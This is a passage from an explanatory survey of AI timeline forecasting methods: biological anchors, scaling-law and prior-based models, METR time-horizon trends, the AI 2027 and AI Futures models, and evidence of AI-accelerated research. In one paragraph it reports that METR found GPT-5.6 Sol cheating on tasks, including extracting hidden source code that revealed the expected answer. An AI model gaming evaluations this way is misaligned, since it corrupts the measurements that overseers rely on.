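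H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience that counts as one example. A model that predicts the next word can be scored almost at once. A model that plays the computer game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, and an evolving animal has to live long enough to reproduce. Nobody knew which of these cases transformative work resembles. Writing an essay takes hours, but Karnofsky points out in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that a model that has learned to write a good next sentence could write the whole essay by repeating that step.

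Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and used three ranges for it. The short range runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium range from there to about 12 days, and the long range from there to about 32 years. Because the horizon multiplies everything else, moving up one range raises the computation several hundredfold.

These three versions are the neural network anchors. Three other anchors use biology differently:

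- The lifetime anchor counts what a brain does while its owner grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, the total is 10²⁴. AI systems learn far less efficiently than children, so Cotra centres her estimate about a thousand times higher, a figure she describes as somewhat arbitrary.
- The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized model but gives it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Each example takes years of experience.
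- The evolution anchor counts the operations done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm that does 10⁴ operations a second. With 10²¹ of them alive at any time for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹.

Cotra then lowers the probability of computing requirements that companies could already have afforded to meet. In 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft player, with about 10²³ operations for around $1 million. If that much computation were enough for transformative AI, somebody would probably have built it already. Cotra therefore rules out anything below 10²³ and gives less weight to values up to 10²⁷. This removes about 30% of the probability under the lifetime anchor and very little under most of the others.

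The table gives the median for each anchor, as Epoch AI summarised them in 2022, and the weight that Cotra assigned.

| Anchor | Median operations for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
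| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Cotra based some of the weights on evidence and others more on her own judgment. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so if the genome anchor were right, a model with a tenth of a mouse's brainpower should have learned to pick up new video games quickly after about $2.25 million of training. Researchers had tried to build such models without much success, so she gave the anchor a weight of only 10%. She told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise, and that most of her critics argued about the weights rather than the anchors.

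According to Epoch AI, the weighted mixture runs from 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor.

### When somebody could afford it

The other half of the model projects how much computation the best-funded developer could buy in year t:

A(t) = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency is 1 for the methods of 2020 and reaches 2 when researchers can get the same result with half the computation. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than the world's annual output.

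Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP. She based that ceiling on projects such as the Manhattan Project. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also expected algorithmic efficiency to double every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

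The forecast is the probability that the required computation C is no greater than the affordable amount:

P(T ≤ t) = P(C ≤ A(t)).

To see how this works, take some invented numbers. Suppose the requirement lies somewhere between 10²⁷ and 10³⁷ operations, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. A developer today can spend $1 billion and gets 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, which makes 10²⁷, so the probability starts at zero. Over the next twenty years, spending grows a hundredfold, computation becomes a hundred times cheaper and algorithms become ten times more efficient. The affordable amount is then

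10¹¹ × 10²⁰ × 10 = 10³².

That covers five of the ten factors of ten, so the chance of transformative AI within twenty years is 50%.

If algorithms become a thousand times more efficient over the same period, instead of ten times, the affordable amount rises to 10³⁴ and the chance rises to 70%. If growth is steady, the median falls from 20 years to about 14. In the last row of the table, growth is at its original rate and the requirement is a hundred times larger throughout.

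| Invented inputs | Affordable in 20 years | Chance within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10³² | 50% | 20 years |
| Algorithms improve 1,000-fold, not 10-fold | 10³⁴ | 70% | 14 years |
| Training needs 100 times as much computation | 10³² | 30% | 28 years |

A hundredfold error in the estimated computing requirement moves the median by only eight years because exponential growth soon makes up the difference, whereas an error in the estimated growth rate has a larger effect with each year of the forecast.

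Cotra's real model behaves much the same way. Its median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and it gave probabilities of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Weighting all the anchors equally hardly changed the probability for the next thirty years, though it did change the probabilities for the next five or ten. *Biological Anchors* revises the model more heavily, dropping the genome anchor, weighting the other five equally, cutting the spending ceiling to a tenth, and changing the rates for economic growth, prices and algorithms. The median moves only to about 2065, partly because faster algorithmic progress offsets some of the delays.

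Cotra's probability for 2100 is only 78% partly because she puts the last 10% of the weight on the possibility that training needs more computation than even the evolution anchor implies. She assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century in that case, so her curve cannot go above 90% before 2100.

### Scaling laws in place of the brain

The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed at Epoch AI, keeps the affordability calculation but uses scaling laws to estimate how much computation is required. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers use more computation, parameters and text.

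Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because people do not write predictably. What matters is the excess, d, by which a model's average error per token is greater than that minimum. (A token is a word or part of a word.) In information theory, d also measures how much evidence each token of human writing gives an ideal judge that a person, and not the model, wrote it. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to reach nine to one needs about

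ln 9 / d ≈ 2.2 / d

tokens. If d is 0.01, that is 220 tokens, or a long paragraph. If d is 0.001, the judge needs 2,200 tokens, which is several pages.

If a model's writing is indistinguishable from a scientist's over the length of a whole research paper, the model can presumably do whatever thinking goes into such a paper. So the forecaster chooses a length of text, works out how small d must be, and uses a scaling law to find how much computation would make it that small. Epoch AI also adjusts for human judges, who need more text than an ideal judge to tell the difference. The computation required rises steeply with length. If d is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.15, doubling the length takes about a hundred times as much computation.

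An important advantage of this method over the anchors is that it relies on prediction errors, which researchers can measure, unlike the number of operations in a nematode's ancestors. It also tends to overestimate the requirement, because a system can do a scientist's job without writing exactly like one. But the forecaster still has to guess how long the text should be, and that guess plays much the same role as Cotra's horizon. The method also assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the experiments behind it, and that a system able to imitate written work has the skills people used to produce it. Some of those skills, such as running an experiment, leave few traces in the text.

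The default median of 2036, which dates from 2023, is sixteen years earlier than Cotra's. The two models should not count as independent evidence, because both rely on similar trends in spending, prices and algorithms.

### Counting failures since 1956

Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should believe who knows only that researchers have been trying to build transformative AI for decades and have not succeeded. He treats each period of research as a trial. If p is the chance of success that seemed reasonable for the first trial, then after n failures the chance of success on the next is

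1 / (1/p + n).

Each failure adds one to the denominator, so the chance falls slowly as failures accumulate. With p = 1/2 the formula becomes 1/(n + 2), which is the chance of heads on Ben's bent coin after n tails in a row. This gives transformative AI an even chance of arriving in the first year of research. That is far too optimistic, so Davidson looked at comparable research efforts to find a more sensible p.

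Take p = 1/300 and count one trial a year from 1956, when AI became a field of research. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1/(300 + 64), or about 0.27%. To find the chance by 2036, multiply the chances of failure for the sixteen years:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379.

Almost all the terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success is 16/379, or about 4%. With p = 1/100, the same steps give 16/179, or about 9%. Tripling the initial chance only about doubles the result, because 64 failures are stronger evidence against a higher initial chance.

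The starting year matters much only when p is high. If serious research began in 2000 rather than 1956, there were 20 failures by 2020, and p = 1/300 gives a 4.8% probability by 2036 instead of 4.2%. With p = 1/2, the same change raises the probability from 20% to 43%.

The definition of a trial can matter much more. AI research has grown enormously, so one might count trials by researchers' working hours or by computation rather than by calendar years. As an invented example, if the sixteen years from 2020 contained as much research as the previous 64, they would count as 64 trials. With p = 1/300, the chance by 2036 would then be 64/427, or 15%. Davidson tried several definitions and combined them with weights that change as failures accumulate. Epoch AI summarizes his combined forecast as 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

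After six more failures, from 2020 to 2026, the simple version puts the chance of success by 2036 at 10/379, or 2.6%. AI systems learned to program and to prove theorems in those years, but the formula counts the years as evidence that transformative AI is further away. This is because it records only whether each trial succeeded, so a near miss counts the same as no progress.

Davidson's defenders can reply that the model is meant to give a starting probability, as its name suggests, which forecasters should then adjust for everything else they know. That is reasonable, but by 2026 forecasters had so much other evidence that the starting probability had little influence on a sensible forecast. It was more useful in 2021, as a reply to people who thought it absurd to give transformative AI any substantial chance of arriving this century.

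### Does the brain say anything about AI?

The best-known criticism of Cotra's model is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. It uses an imaginary dialogue that opens in 1988 with Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who had estimated the brain's processing power, extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted human-level AI for around 2010. Computers reached his estimate in 2008, about when he expected, but human-level AI did not follow.

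Cotra attributes Moravec's error to counting the computation needed to run a brain and leaving out the much larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky accepts the correction but thinks the more basic mistake was to assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a brain. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. They presumably use computation just as differently, and knowing less about that difference doesn't give us a reason to expect the two amounts to match.

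*Biological Anchors* makes the same point with a parody. A Victorian scientist wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The moon already travels through space, so the scientist assumes that ships will too once they are as large as the moon. In 1858 the largest ship is about 200 metres long, and ship lengths double every 18 years. The scientist thinks the moon is 350 kilometres across, which means ships will reach its size in 2052. The arithmetic is correct, but the moon's size has nothing to do with when ships will be able to travel through space.

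One reply is that the anchors can be useful without matching AI's real requirement. If evolution produced intelligence with 10⁴¹ operations, a method only as efficient as evolution would need about that many, and a better one would need fewer. The anchor would then give a latest plausible date, a point Karnofsky made in the title of his follow-up, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. This answers the comparison with the moon, because a repeat of evolution probably would produce intelligence, whereas nobody has a reason to think a moon-sized ship would fly.

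The reply works best for the evolution anchor, though someone would still have to build a suitable environment for the artificial animals. It is weaker for the neural network anchors, which make up most of the forecast. Those anchors assume that the training methods of 2020 would succeed with large enough networks, which biology does not prove. Karnofsky answers that even if new ideas are needed, the forecast would be too early only if researchers took longer to find them than the decades the model already allows.

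### New ideas and better algorithms

Yudkowsky also denied that a single efficiency factor can represent progress in algorithms. He expected AGI to come from methods that nobody had yet invented, which would use computation differently rather than just use less of it. If algorithms had only become about fifty times more efficient since 2006, then 2006 techniques with fifty times the computation should reproduce any AI achievement of 2021, which he thought was plainly false.

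*Biological Anchors* reports several replies. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so computation probably explained more of the progress. Researchers also tend to find new methods once they have the hardware to try them. Mark Xu added that every algorithm stops improving beyond a certain amount of computation, and that newer algorithms mainly raise this limit. On that view, new methods let an old trend continue, and a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing what those methods will be.

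Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, used data from computer chess to compare progress in hardware and software. With modern software, a competitor could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of a thousand, which suggests that hardware mattered more. But Christiano also acknowledged that 1995 software could hardly reach the 2015 standard on any amount of hardware, and by that measure software mattered far more.

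Both results are correct, and together they show a problem with Cotra's formula. It multiplies by a single factor for gains in algorithmic efficiency, but the size of those gains depends on the task used to measure them. She took her factor mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That figure covers only gains in reaching a level of performance that already existed in 2012.

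New methods could also make the forecast wrong in either direction. The next one might need less computation, or it might need more, as deep learning did compared with what Moravec had imagined. Yudkowsky thought new methods would more likely make AI arrive sooner. He thought training in 2021 was wasteful, closer to evolution's blind search than to a child's learning, and he expected it to become more like a child's learning as the field progressed.

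*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the same blogger, finds that each side was partly right. No new paradigm had overturned the trends by early 2026, and most progress came from using more computation, as Cotra had assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. Some commentators think he deserves more credit, because from 2024 developers made large gains by letting models compute for longer before answering, which Cotra's model did not include. The retrospective treats this change as too small to count as a new paradigm.

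Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Cotra's 2020 report gave a date around 2050, which matched a joke known as Platt's law, that people always predict AI is thirty years away. Matthew Barnett checked the law against a collection of past forecasts and found that the full set did not fit it well. The median forecast was 25 years away after he removed every prediction later than 2100, a step he called arbitrary. Cotra's defenders had a stronger argument than these statistics, because her report tried to show that the same method would still have pointed to about 2050 if applied in earlier years, whereas under Platt's law the predicted date would keep moving later.

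### Guesses inside the formulas

Cotra's report is 169 pages long, but a few numbers that she chose by judgement determine much of the result. Putting such guesses into a formula can make them look like measurements. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that so elaborate a model could depend on one or two vague inputs. The complaint was mainly about the continued fall in computing prices, but also about algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra said she had researched less than any other main part of the model. Her estimate of algorithmic efficiency turned out to do more than any other input to make her forecast too late.

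Filan suggested to Cotra that using numbers from biology might create false precision. She replied that several outside comparisons, including Davidson's, had left her with a range of roughly 10 to 80 years, rather than one to a thousand. She thought that people who extrapolated from their impressions of AI were more overconfident than she was.

Even so, her range was probably too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, noted that she gave the required computation a very wide distribution but used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. In the invented example above, changing only the rate of algorithmic progress moved the median by six years. If Cotra had put a distribution on that rate too, the model would have given more probability to early dates.

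The model also had enthusiastic defenders. One reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the forum post in which Cotra announced the model, compared it to the climate models that replaced simple extrapolations of temperature. The reviewer argued that the model assumes very little. For example, someone who thinks data will be scarcer than computation can raise the requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with one in data collection. On this view, everyone should work from some version of Cotra's model instead of averaging its date with those from other methods.

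That flexibility helps locate disagreements, but it doesn't make the date more believable, because a framework that can accommodate almost any opinion will give a date that reflects the user's own assumptions. Readers could change the rate of algorithmic progress from the start, and Cotra expected many of them to want to, but they still needed to know what rate to use.

### What replaced these models

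Cotra (2022) recalls that a median of about 2050 was close to her all-things-considered view when she published her model, but two years later she had moved to 2040. In 2023 Davidson published a successor to the model in which AI systems could speed up the research that improves them. According to the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The retrospective describes a date in the 2050s as plausible now only for people who expect current methods to fail.

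The leading models of 2026 still allow for AI to accelerate its own development, but they start from what AI systems can already do, such as how long a task they can finish or how much they speed up an engineer, rather than from how many operations a brain performs. Cotra could hardly have built such a model in 2020, because AI systems could do so little of an engineer's job that there was almost no trend to extend. Yudkowsky's objection to using brains does not apply to the newer models, but their builders have to decide which achievements to measure, an argument Cotra had used biology to avoid.

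## Models that extend measured trends in AI performance

By 2025, AI systems could do enough of a programmer's job for forecasters to measure how much they could do, plot the results by date and extend the trend. Most of these forecasters use the time horizons that METR measures. The calculation is simple, and forecasters disagree mainly about whether the trend will keep its present shape and what an AI system with a given time horizon could do in a real job.

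### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. To find the length of a task, it usually pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is

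p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂h − log₂t))).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope b determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%. If b is 0.7, for example, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has an average success rate of about 50% on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success rate also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

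### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait until it grows from h to a target H is

d × log₂(H/h).

The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began a round of its panel survey. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take log₂(167/1.5) ≈ 6.8 doublings. That would take 27 months, until July 2028, if the horizon doubles every four months, or 48 months, until April 2030, if it doubles every seven.

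The forecast changes when METR publishes a longer horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. To reach a working month from there, the horizon must double 5.7 more times, which would take 23 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower one.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra describes a forecast of this kind that she made early in 2026. The best 50% horizon was then about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after the five-hour model, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that estimate literally, but it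 was only one doubling below her year-end median.

### How fast the horizon is doubling

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table uses the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). These are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend.

| AI models included | Doubling time | Wait from 1.5 to 167 hours |
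|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 44 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 29 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 20 months |

Anyone who extends the trend must choose which period of data to fit, and the choice moves the forecast date by two years. A long period averages out random variation between individual models, while a short, recent one gives more weight to current training methods but relies on few measurements. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's fit in October 2026 gave a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 104 to 158 days.

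The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

Extending the trend also assumes that every doubling of task length is equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth in time horizons in 2023 and 2024 may therefore have required little improvement in AI. But growth did not slow once the horizon passed 30 minutes. METR's estimates rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released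 nine months later, which is a doubling every 3.7 months.

METR's figures for how long tasks take people are another weak point. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which equals about five months of progress at four months per doubling. It would not change the slope of the trend, because it would multiply every horizon by the same amount. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope, but the analysis could not test for this.

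By mid-2026, the tests were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) then tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in that setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The lowest and highest figures are over four and a half doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

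### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author, and Eli Lifland was a co-author. They also published a timelines model to forecast when AI would reach the level of a "superhuman coder", a system that could do all the coding done by a leading AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply.

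One version of the model extended METR's trend to the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and accounted for AI tools speeding up research along the way. It gave substantial weight to an accelerating trend, in which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

The scenario's dates did not come directly from this model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median was later. The model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he forecast 2030 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes.

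### How the shape of the curve sets the date

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. Its most important target was the accelerating trend. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months. However large n becomes, the total never reaches 10d. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

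| Target horizon | Doublings from 1.5 hours | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 6.8 | 27 months | 20 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 10.4 | 42 months | 27 months |
| Ten working years | 13.7 | 55 months | 31 months |
| No limit | infinite | never | 40 months |

With an accelerating curve, the present horizon also has little effect on the forecast. If the best AI system could do only tasks that take a person one second, tasks that take a working month would be 19.2 doublings away. At a constant four months per doubling, reaching them would take more than six years. With the accelerating curve it would take 35 months, only 15 months longer than if the system could already do tasks of an hour and a half. titotal showed that the published model behaved in this way, so its early dates came largely from the assumed shape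 of the curve and would still have been early with almost any measured horizon. The critique objected too that the accelerating curve, extended backwards, fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly. METR had likewise found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also goes to infinity at a finite date.

Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the accelerating curve on conceptual grounds. He argued that an AI system that can do any task a person can, however long, has no finite time horizon. If such a system will ever exist, the horizon must become infinite at some date, which cannot happen on a curve with a constant doubling time.

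In METR's formula, the time horizon depends on how well a system does at short tasks and on the slope b, which measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b approached zero, the 50% horizon would grow without limit, even if performance on short tasks stayed the same. In the forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one contributor argues that the slopes of successive models make this plausible. People also fail more often at longer tasks, and the contributor thinks the slope for Claude Opus 4.5 had already roughly reached the human one. But the slope estimates are noisy, and the contributor advises against extrapolating them on their own.

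Lifland's argument supports a bend somewhere, but it doesn't give the bend's date or size. If each doubling took 2% less time instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 200 months instead of 40, and the two curves would be hard to tell apart in a few years of noisy data. On this point titotal was right. The model's date depended more on a choice that METR's measurements could not settle than on the measurements themselves, though a reader could easily have taken it for a finding from them. A blogger, titotal, stress-tested this model, but Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions routinely do this for influential forecasting models.

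### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers. This milestone is similar to the superhuman coder but somewhat easier to reach.

The new model links AI abilities to effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted upwards as algorithms improve. This lets it represent feedback. As AI systems get better at coding, they add to the work of a company's engineers, so the company finds better algorithms sooner. Effective compute then grows faster, which further improves the next systems. The model also includes trends in human labour and computing hardware, so a slower build-up of data centres would make its forecasts later. A METR researcher later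 published a simplified version that forecasts nearly full automation of AI research, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

The first version still used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were giving more weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's engineers.

A simplified version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If it needed an uplift of 32, the median in the full model, it would arrive less than four months later. The method's main attraction is that its forecast depends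 much less on the chosen target than a forecast based on time horizons does.

The model's weakness is that nobody has measured present uplift well. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, an uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030.

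Another method extrapolated the growth of AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves only a little weight, because one person with a settled view chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing inputs.

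### How the dates moved

The table shows each forecaster's medians. Kokotajlo's dates for the Automated Coder come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
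| End of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's date moved later during 2025, even though the new milestone was easier, and then moved earlier again. The August 2026 forecasts gave slightly earlier dates than the April ones. The milestone in the last row is the hardest of the three, because it requires AI to replace a company's human researchers as well as its programmers.

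Some of the change in forecast dates that newspapers reported came from comparing results based on different people's inputs. The model's website lets visitors choose whose inputs to use, and it originally defaulted to Lifland's, which give later dates. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the project switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs to reduce confusion, and both men's own medians for AGI had shifted gradually since *AI 2027*.

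The published medians also include adjustments made outside the model. In August, with Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He lowered this to 60%, partly because he thought its forecast was overconfident.

### What a benchmark trend leaves out

METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs, because each is self-contained, comes with clear instructions and has a result that a program can score. The people whose times serve as the human baseline were new to each task, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to what a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need much less time. AI performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

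In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also asked AI models to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while some of their other abilities continued to improve exponentially. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI. None of the six models tested on Epoch AI's own work met its standard for employees, and the six included the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

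OpenAI has measured success on its researchers' actual tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By METR's measure, the best public models had passed a 50% horizon of ten hours early in the year. But in October, agents still failed more than half the time at two- to four-hour tasks from OpenAI's own work. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

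The same data also show rapid progress. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. A forecaster might therefore keep METR's growth rate but start from a much shorter horizon. But for a milestone that requires reliable work, Naam's 80% figures are more relevant, and they give less support to the early dates.

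Even an 80% success rate may be too low for an AI system that works without supervision. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and the chances are independent, a system that completes each step 80% of the time finishes the project 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. An agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes could do much better than this calculation suggests. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because a few broken tasks could distort it, but it expects the trend to be similar.

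It is also hard to say what horizon an Automated Coder needs. METR counts a task as month-long only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. Much of a company's software work can be split, so a system with a horizon well below a month might do most of it. The rest may require knowledge of the company that no benchmark task includes. The choice of target greatly affects the forecast, as the table of targets shows. With a constant four-month doubling time, moving the target from a working month to ten working years delays the forecast by 28 months.

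### When progress speeds up

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI helping with the research.

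The AI Futures Project published its new forecast five days later. Surveys cannot be updated that quickly. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest results. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was still answering when the Mythos measurement came out in May, and that measurement was already within the range that its experts and superforecasters had forecast for the end of the year.

But rerunning a simple trend model may not reveal a change in pace. One or two new points above a line fitted to seven years of data barely move the slope, and the modeller must decide whether to discard the older points. The formula for the waiting time doesn't include what caused the change, so it can't help with that decision. If developers sped up progress by spending more on a new training method, the pace may fall back once that spending can't grow as fast. If AI systems are speeding up their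 own development, the pace should rise further. A survey respondent who knows the cause can allow for it without an equation, although the survey may not record that they did.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. The AI Futures Model includes a term for AI-assisted research, but less than three months earlier it had still put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even when run with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets.

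Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those histories was February 2027. Also requiring a match to a smaller speed-up in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but the forecast then depends on a small and unusual subset of the model's simulations. If the error came from something missing in the model, the remaining histories are missing it too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

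The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they moved in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of the milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that much of the evidence was available months earlier in Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures about their pace.

Outsiders cannot check the most important input to the November forecast, though they can change the inputs and immediately see a new date. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

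## What is gained by asking about intermediate inputs

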